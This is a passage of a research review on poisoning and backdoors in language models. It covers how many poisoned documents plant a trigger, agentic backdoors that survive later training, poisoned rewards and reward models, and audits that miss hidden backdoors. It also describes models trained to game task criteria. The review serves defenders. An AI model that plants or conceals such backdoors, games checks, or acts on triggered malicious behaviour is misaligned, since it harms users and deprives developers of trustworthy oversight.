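Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

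The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test for this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

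With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, apparently because that was too few for the behavior to emerge. In the training curves that Anthropic published with the study, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to write gibberish only after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model needed somewhat more.

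For a model of fixed size, the number of poisoned documents needed changed little between the runs with half and double the clean text, a fourfold difference. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution, but this result makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update contains.

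### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

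They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted a formula to these results in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would require only about five more poisoned ones. Many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact form means little.

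The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only when the training procedure stays the same. On the 1,000-example dataset, changing the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

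Clean examples that contradict the planted behaviour weaken it faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, training it on 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. To choose such examples, a developer must first guess what the planted behaviour is.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full sequence of training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Anthropic also cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than writing gibberish.

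### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and a full training sequence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would let an attacker take over the machine.

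The main result is a 92.7% success rate for the largest model. This is a pass@32 score, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the malicious command. The table also gives the rate per answer. One trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it.

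| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 answers | Ordinary trigger, per answer | Rare trigger, any of 32 answers | Rare trigger, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that counting a success in any of 32 answers is fair because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single encounter, the per-answer rate is the relevant one, and at 50.9% it is still alarming. If every prompt had a 10.9% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would succeed 97.5% of the time, but the middle model reached only 51.9%, so some prompts must have been far more effective than others. Training runs also varied widely, with that model's score ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds.

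Later training barely affected the backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, 91.3% after training on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and 92.7% after GRPO on command-line tasks. The GRPO result is expected because the clean tasks did not contain the trigger, and without it the model almost never produced the malicious command, so the reward had almost nothing to penalize. The GRPO stage was also short, with only 200 distinct tasks.

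Ordinary tests gave no warning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

### Why 0.1% of pretraining text is a lot

In this experiment, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 10 billion tokens.

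Hu and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned documents, with one run per setting. With the rare trigger in the largest model, the rate at which the attack succeeded in at least one of 32 answers fell from 20.0% with the full amount to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. In the 2,500-document run, it succeeded in 0.07% of individual answers. None of the five runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes, produced the malicious command after fine-tuning.

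So 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple behaviour that the researchers measured straight after pretraining, but not for a specific harmful action that had to survive further training. We can't tell from the smaller runs whether the harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 0.6% success in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, although the amount of clean text grew steadily with model size. These results come from single runs, which are too noisy to explain the pattern.

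Planting a document on the web also does not guarantee that a model will train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted on other people's web pages would reach the final training set. They examined about 180,000 pages from a public web crawl, simulated developers' data-cleaning filters, and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

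### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened a backdoor or made little difference. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a backdoor formed only after clean data was added. The name refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' clearest case uses lists of numbers. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for prompts that mentioned one name. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can still pick up a trait from such data if it started as a copy of the model that wrote the data. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the ordinary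 model had written for other prompts, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

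The effect also occurred with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for small tasks under an instruction to care only about the grade. In the clean examples, the model completed similar tasks honestly under a normal instruction. Every training set had 970 examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers under the poisoned examples' instruction |
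|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| All 970 examples poisoned | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% |

Replacing four-fifths of the bad examples with good ones therefore more than doubled the rate. Under the normal instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. The increase is moderate, and the rates are somewhat inflated because Clarke and colleagues used each run's worst point during training.

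### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears with one kind of task, such as continuing a list of numbers. Training can therefore link the trait to the task, the trigger or both. If it links the trait to the task, an ordinary question containing the trigger will not bring the trait out. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which rules out that link and leaves the trigger as the explanation.

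Let t be how strongly the model links the trait to the task, and g how strongly it links the trait to the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of the same task, training minimizes

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g²

The first term is small when the model shows the trait on poisoned examples, and the second when it does not show it on clean ones. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because the trigger is a small part of the prompt and the model has to change more to rely on it. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

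g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

They use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term in the denominator is 30 and g is only 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples reduces that term to 0.015 and raises g to 76%. The number of poisoned examples still matters. With only 100, the middle term is 15, so g stays near 6% however much clean data the developer adds. In the number-list experiment, Qwen3-8B likewise needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the trait.

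The formula also implies that the clean data must resemble the poisoned data, since unrelated examples provide no evidence about the link between task and trait. The results mostly matched this prediction. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 6.0% when the clean data was school mathematics problems, no higher than with poisoned data alone, and 9.7% when it was general instructions.

The explanation is incomplete. A small Gemma model learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, which the formula does not predict. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models, so it is uncertain how common the effect is in large training runs. The effect also occurred in an image classifier. When they trained it on 500 mislabelled images of digits that carried a small mark, it applied the wrong label to 9.8% of marked digits of other kinds. Adding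 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits raised this to 60.5%.

### Checking examples one by one

A developer might vet a new batch of data by reading each example or by fine-tuning a test copy of the model on the batch alone. Both checks could fail. A reader would find nothing wrong with the number lists, because none of them contains the trait. A test copy trained only on the reward-gaming examples would give misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, against 4.3% for the original model, and a small test could easily miss that difference. Fine-tuning on the batch alone also leaves out the rest of the training set, which affects how much harm the batch does.

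A better check would be for the developer to train the test copy on the suspect batch mixed with clean data of the same kind. The developer would also have to test the copy with prompts that share the batch's distinctive features, since the model trained on the mixture looked normal when given an ordinary instruction. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that show where data came from, such as a template that only one supplier uses, but they have not tested this.

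### The lethal dose

The effect of clean data also depends on how hard the correct behaviour is to learn. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the best possible learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately on some input, no defence can guarantee accuracy on that input once more than about N/n of the N training examples are poisoned. This threshold is approximate up to a constant factor, and the attacker may remove examples as well as add them.

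For a training set of N = 10,000, the limits are:

| Clean examples needed, n | Poisoned examples tolerable, about N/n | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The intuition comes from drawing n examples at random from a training set of N. If N/n of the examples in the set are poisoned, the draw contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n clean examples can't rely on getting them. The poisoned share that causes this is 1/n, which shrinks as the learner needs more examples.

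One known defence splits the training set into separate blocks of n examples, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. With n = 10, the 10,000 examples make 1,000 blocks. If every model trained on a clean block gives the right answer, an attacker has to corrupt about 500 blocks, with at least one poisoned example in each. With n = 1,000 there are ten blocks, and five poisoned examples can be enough to tie the vote. Both figures are half of N/n, so the defence matches the conjecture up to a constant factor.

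Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simple classification problems, including one in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, but not in general. The conjecture also describes the most that the best defence could achieve, so a model trained in the ordinary way may fail with far fewer than N/n poisoned examples.

If the conjecture carries over to language models, clean behaviour that is easy to learn should resist poisoning better than behaviour that is hard to learn. A model that needs only ten examples to learn to answer in the user's language could in principle tolerate many poisoned ones, while a subtle legal judgement that takes thousands of examples to learn would be easier to disrupt. This extrapolates from classification, and no experiment described here tests it.

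The same reasoning shows why clean data offers so little protection against a backdoor. The number n depends on the input. Thousands of clean examples may bear on the answer to an arithmetic question, but none directly shows what to do when a question contains a trigger absent from the clean data. The model can only generalize from other inputs, for instance by treating an unfamiliar string as irrelevant, and a modest number of poisoned documents can override that default. Adding a billion clean tokens without the trigger increases N but adds almost no evidence about the triggered case. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents needed in Souly's experiments barely changed as the clean data grew.

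### Behaviour without a trigger

A broad disposition, such as dishonesty or a preference for one company's products, has to show up on ordinary prompts, where clean data also teaches the model how to respond. The poisoned share of the data should therefore matter more, and the available evidence mostly supports this.

Graf and colleagues planted preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tested poisoned shares from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens and kept each share the same across model sizes, so the largest model saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the resulting bias was roughly the same across sizes, particularly at the higher shares, although it would be expected to grow if the number of poisoned tokens alone decided the outcome. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed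 much of the bias, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. In Hu's experiments, by contrast, the triggered backdoor grew stronger with model size and survived fine-tuning.

False beliefs also depend on the proportion of poisoned text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining models of several sizes on text that contained false statements, and a higher proportion of poisoned text changed more of their answers from correct to false. When all the text was poisoned, answers shifted after about 100,000 tokens. That is fewer than in Souly's 250 documents, but those were mixed with clean text.

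*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured general damage to models by testing how much worse they predict clean text when a share ε of their training text is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity shrank as ε did, roughly following a power law, C × ε^a, in which C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts a = 2, because corruption moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the move. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data.

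Another possible reason broad changes are harder to plant is that an attacker who wants a model to be dishonest everywhere needs poison that generalizes. The Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns an attack on one known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that extending the conjecture to attacks on all inputs at once may overestimate their power, because examples that corrupt one prediction may not affect another. Emergent misalignment shows that some narrow data does generalize broadly when a model trains on nothing else.

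### How dilution turns a disposition into a backdoor

Mixing in clean data can make emergent misalignment seem to disappear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the same questions requested answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

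Nobody had planted a trigger in these datasets. The clean conversations taught the model to behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the bad examples. This is close to what Clarke and colleagues describe, except that insecure code alone already caused broad misalignment, so the clean data only limited where it appeared.

Later training on clean data can also leave misbehavior that standard tests miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues found that after as many as 10,000 benign examples, models could look aligned on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from code. The two findings are compatible if the first paper's tests contained no such cues.

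A developer therefore cannot treat a low rate of bad answers on ordinary prompts as proof that dilution has worked. But a disposition confined to code-like prompts gives the poisoner much less than a model that is dishonest everywhere. In every demonstration that 50 to 250 poisoned items can be enough amid much more clean data, the model learned a narrow behaviour tied to a trigger: writing gibberish, switching language or, in fine-tuning, answering harmful requests. None shows that so few items can give a model a broad, untriggered disposition when the rest of its data is clean.

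Even with one kind of bad data, the number and share of bad examples do not fully determine the result. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different selections of 5% of a set of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on one selection produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another produced them only 20% of the time. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a poisoner who chose them using one model could not be sure they would work as well on another.

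## Poisoning the reinforcement learning stage, and detecting it

In the experiments on poisoned text, the attacker wrote the unwanted behaviour into the training data and the model learned to copy it. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so an attacker can influence only which prompts it trains on and which answers earn a reward. This makes some attacks harder, but it also gives attackers ways to interfere that do not exist when a model learns from fixed text.

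### Who could reach the training

| Point of influence | What control of it allows | Who could realistically reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Choosing some of the questions, and often the listed answers | Contributors to public problem sets, data suppliers, customers of a fine-tuning service |
| Automatic graders | Deciding which answers pass | The developer's staff, authors of shared checking code, intruders |
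| Reward models | Scoring answers to any prompt | Publishers of downloadable reward models, suppliers of their training data |
| Human votes | Favouring some of the answers a model gives | Paid annotators, and ordinary users if the developer trains on their feedback |
| Environments | Setting the tasks, the tools and the conditions for success | Vendors and open-source contributors who build them |

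Prompts are the easiest of these for an attacker to reach, because developers collect them from many places. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Li group behind polymath learning), a survey with its own experiments, found that researchers studying attacks most often assume the attacker can add training data but cannot change the model's weights. Altering a grader or reward model has a much wider effect than planting a prompt, because the grader or reward model scores every rollout in its part of the training, while a planted prompt affects only its own small share.

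An attacker can manipulate public votes without any special access. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers could tell with very high accuracy which model had written an answer, so a dishonest voter could consistently favour one company's models. They warned the site's operators in August 2024 and proposed logins and limits on how fast people can vote. The same weakness would affect training if a developer used such votes as preference data.

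The reward hacking experiments showed that an environment can teach bad behaviour without any attacker, but an environment's effect is hard to predict. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes training 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments. Larger models were safer in some environments but exploited others more harmfully.

### How often the behaviour has to appear

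Whichever part of training an attacker can access, the reward can reinforce only behaviour that the model samples. With eight rollouts per prompt, a behaviour with probability 0.01 per rollout appears in about 8% of groups, and one with probability 0.001 appears in under 1%. Doubling the group size to 16 helps, but *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5% of groups still contain no success when the success rate is 10%.

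If an attacker plants 100 prompts and the developer makes five passes through the data, the planted prompts produce 500 groups, each containing the eight rollouts sampled for one prompt in one pass.

| Probability per rollout at the start | Groups of 8 that contain the behaviour | Expected number among 500 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 285 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4 |
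| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.004 |

These figures hold the probability fixed. In a real run, each reinforced success makes the next one more likely, so a behaviour that starts at 1% could quickly become common. One that starts at one in a million will almost certainly never appear, so the planted prompts will give the reward nothing to reinforce. A poisoner can therefore amplify a latent behaviour much more easily than create an absent one.

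The condition is easier to meet than it looks, for two reasons. First, it depends on the behaviour's probability on the planted prompt, which an attacker who writes that prompt can influence, although the behaviour must then carry over to prompts the attacker did not write. Second, earlier supervised training may have made the behaviour common before reinforcement learning begins.

### Tests of the condition

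Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, came closest to testing this directly. They trained models by supervised fine-tuning, then trained a reward model on human preferences and used it for reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization. They poisoned either stage or both to try to plant a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests.

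| Supervised stage | Reward model's data | Backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Success rate near zero |
| Clean | 5% poisoned | No meaningful success |
| Poisoned | 5% poisoned | Strong |

The supervised poison made up only 90 of 24,500 examples, but it gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% before reinforcement learning. The last two rows fit the reachability condition well. The poisoned preferences could evidently favour the behaviour, since they sustained it when the model already showed it. They most likely failed on their own because a model without the supervised poison almost never produced the behaviour, so there was almost nothing to reward.

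Sanderson and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of prewritten answers and needs no sampling. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, poisoning 2% of the pairs gave the backdoor a 100% success rate with no help from the supervised stage. This difference is also expected, because the pairs contain the full behaviour.

The first row of the table seems to conflict with other findings. Hu's pretraining backdoor survived GRPO almost unchanged. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks made an agent better at its job but did not remove a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. The difference is probably due to the kind of clean training used. Sanderson's training used harmful requests and rewarded harmless answers, so it worked directly against the backdoor's behaviour, while the agent tasks rewarded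 only completion and never contained the trigger. Clean reinforcement learning can suppress a backdoor, but a developer cannot count on this when the training tasks have little to do with the planted behaviour.

The calculation also fits the earlier experiment in which rewards failed to plant random numbers that a model never guessed.

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their study because, with rule-based rewards, it has no preference labels to poison. But an attacker can still poison its prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 200 added items, about 2% of the training data, to plant a backdoor that weakens a model's refusals. They did not alter the program that checks the answers.

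### What an ordinary user can change by voting

Some developers periodically retrain their models on users' votes of approval or disapproval. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what one user could do with only prompts and votes. In most experiments, they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them poisoned, and compared its behaviour before and after.

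On questions with two options, the model went from choosing a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% with 100 poisoned ratings mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, which is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in Souly's experiments.

A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so 65% may show that the training made the model unsure more than it made the model believe in the animal. On open-ended questions, which are a harder test, the model went back to what it had learned before, even with as many as 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the false information in 16% of its answers. Using DPO instead of their main training method, Hillel and colleagues reported 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5%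 for open-ended ones. They call the two methods comparable, but the effects with DPO are much smaller.

The exception was insecure code. After training with 200 poisoned ratings, the model used a common insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overriding its knowledge with a new idea. Programmers often use that setting, so a model will have seen it many times, while no text describes the invented animal.

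### Poisoned preferences and reward models

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) showed early on that tampering with preference data can plant a backdoor that disables a model's refusals.

More recent papers study how much tampering an attack needs. An attacker may add new pairs of answers or only reverse the labels on existing pairs, so that the worse answer counts as the better one. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds pairs may need a large number of them to mislead this kind of training. For reversed labels, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives conditions, called certificates, under which no choice of K reversals can succeed. Random errors also do harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO deteriorated quickly as the share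 of reversed labels grew, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better. A method that resists scattered errors may still fail against an attacker who concentrates the reversals on one subject.

A reward model spreads the influence of poisoned preference data because it scores answers that nobody has labelled. It assigns each answer a number r, and training adjusts these numbers so that the predicted chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), matches people's choices. Developers often download a finished reward model instead of training one.

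*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) showed how easily further training can reverse such a model's preferences. Puri and Prakash took two leading open reward models, already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs that marked harmful advice as the better answer. All the pairs came from one subject, either medicine or finance. They then tested the models on other kinds of advice, from legal problems to home repairs.

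Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of cases in the seven other subjects, and after training on financial pairs, it did so in 97.3%. A control model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs to prefer the politer of two sound answers, preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of cases overall. The effect was much weaker on broad questions unrelated to advice, such as what the model would wish for, where the medical version preferred the harmful answer 16.9% of the time and the financial version 36.9%.

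A standard quality test would have given little warning. On RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, the altered versions lost about five points overall but still beat the unaltered Qwen-based model. Their safety scores fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but many users choose a model by its overall score.

The same pairs had less effect on ordinary language models. Before DPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 24.8% of cases, and afterward it did so in about 70%. Yet the judge counted none of the trained model's 800 open-ended answers as misaligned, so a model can evidently prefer the harmful answer in a pair without writing harmful answers itself.

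Fine-tuning also shrank the differences between scores. Before it, the Llama-based model rated sound advice 37 points higher than harmful advice on average. Afterwards, it rated harmful advice about three points higher. A gap this small may still be enough to influence training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a consistent gap of three points has much the same effect as one of 37.

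The bad pairs were the only data in the fine-tuning run, so the experiment resembles few-example training more than a diluted attack. It does not show that 1,000 bad pairs among 26 million would have the same effect. A realistic attacker would fine-tune a public reward model and publish the altered version. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against their altered reward models, and they describe the supply-chain risk as inferred rather than demonstrated.

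### When changing rewards is cheap

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when an attack on rewards is feasible in linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class of problems. In these, a learner moves through a series of situations and picks an action in each. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of known features, and the probability of each next situation is linear in the same features.

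The attacker in this setting watches the training and can change any reward before the learner sees it. The attack counts as efficient if the total size of these changes grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, T, and the learner follows the attacker's chosen behaviour in all but a share of episodes that approaches zero as T grows. If the total grew like √T, for example, poisoning a run 100 times as long would require only ten times as much total change.

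The theorem turns this into a test. Look for a false set of feature weights that meets three conditions:

- In every situation that the chosen behaviour leads to, its action looks better than every alternative by at least some margin ε.
- The rewards for the chosen actions themselves stay the same.
- The weights stay within a fixed bound.

If the largest possible ε is positive, an attack can succeed with little tampering. If it is zero or negative, any successful attack requires an amount of tampering proportional to T, even against a learner with no defences.

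The second condition explains why an attack can require little tampering with rewards. The attacker changes a reward only when the learner takes an action other than the target action, and the learner tries those alternatives less often as it learns that they earn less. Whether this is possible depends on how the actions share features. Suppose each reward is one feature multiplied by a shared weight of 0.8. The target action has a feature value of 0.5 and earns 0.4, while a rival has a value of 1 and earns 0.8. Keeping the target's reward at 0.4 forces the weight to stay at 0.8, so the rival still earns more and no attack can succeed with so little tampering. If each action had its own weight, the attacker could make the rival appear worthless without changing the target's reward.

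Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, using learned linear approximations. It separated the easily poisoned cases from the resistant ones, but they caution that it gives no guarantee for the original, non-linear environments. The theorem applies even less directly to language models, because it covers learners that explore well enough to find the best action, and a language model may never sample the behaviour an attacker wants. A language model that meets the theorem's condition could therefore still resist poisoning.

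### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer who suspects poisoning often has the model from before the suspect training. Comparing the two versions can reveal what changed even if nobody knows the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways to do this on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method compares the two models' weights, internal activity or output probabilities and turns the difference into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

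The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of these settings used models trained to behave like the original on ordinary text, and this training badly weakened the methods that compare activity or outputs. Other changes to a model hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from those methods, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

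Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, since it requires knowing the right word in advance. A real auditor would have to pick that word out of long lists of unrelated ones. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were evidence only that the model had trained on certain prompts. The researchers also report that an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%. It is one of the few methods tested against poisoning in reinforcement learning, because its tests included models trained on poisoned human feedback.

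Internal activity may also reveal broad misalignment that has no planted trigger. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that it associates with a "toxic persona". In the paper's experiments, the amount by which this activity increased after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers identified the pattern using models they already knew to be misaligned, so the result does not show how well it would work on unfamiliar cases.

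### Auditing task by task

Some poisoning affects a whole task and needs no special phrase to trigger it. For example, a model might mention one company whenever someone asks it for a poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for this without access to the weights. It first runs the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from 141 kinds of task and picks the three where their next-word predictions differ most. It then samples answers from both models for those tasks and looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. It reports poisoning if one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task.

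The method was tested on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Detection correlated closely with attack strength, and the method raised few false alarms on clean models. Access to the models' internal states did not help the method find the right task.

Because of the 60% threshold, the audit will pass a model that inserts the wording in, say, a third of its answers. It can also detect the poisoning only if the affected task is on the auditor's list. Sun and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, and the poison in their study was a word, a sentence or a category of words. A model with a disposition such as dishonesty need not repeat any particular phrase, so this kind of search would probably miss it.

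### Training that resists harmful rewards

The reachability condition can also help a defender. If a model gives nearly the same refusal to every harmful request, the rewards within a group do not differ and reinforcement learning has nothing to amplify. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this idea. Before release, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the model's answers to harmful requests less random. A second component makes the model worse at harmful tasks if someone pushes it away from those answers.

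Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, the defence reduced a score for harmful answers by 52.4%. Two earlier defences, designed against supervised fine-tuning, reduced it by 2.7% and 10.1%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 0.3% with the new defence.

As Sanderson's results would predict, the defence can fail if supervised examples first put the missing behaviour back into the model's samples, because rewards can then reinforce it. Feng and colleagues combine their method with a defence built for supervised training to counter attacks that begin this way. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly found that a defence made for one phase of fine-tuning seldom worked against attacks from another, and that its success also depended on the model.

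Token Buncher protects a released model from the person who fine-tunes it. A developer worried about a few bad items in its own data has a different problem, because it wants its model to keep learning from rewards.

### Repairs that hide the problem

Developers can also try to repair the damage after bad data has entered training. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common repairs and found that each could leave bad behaviour that a cue would still trigger. After two of them, dilution and later training on clean data, models still misbehaved on code-like prompts, as described earlier.

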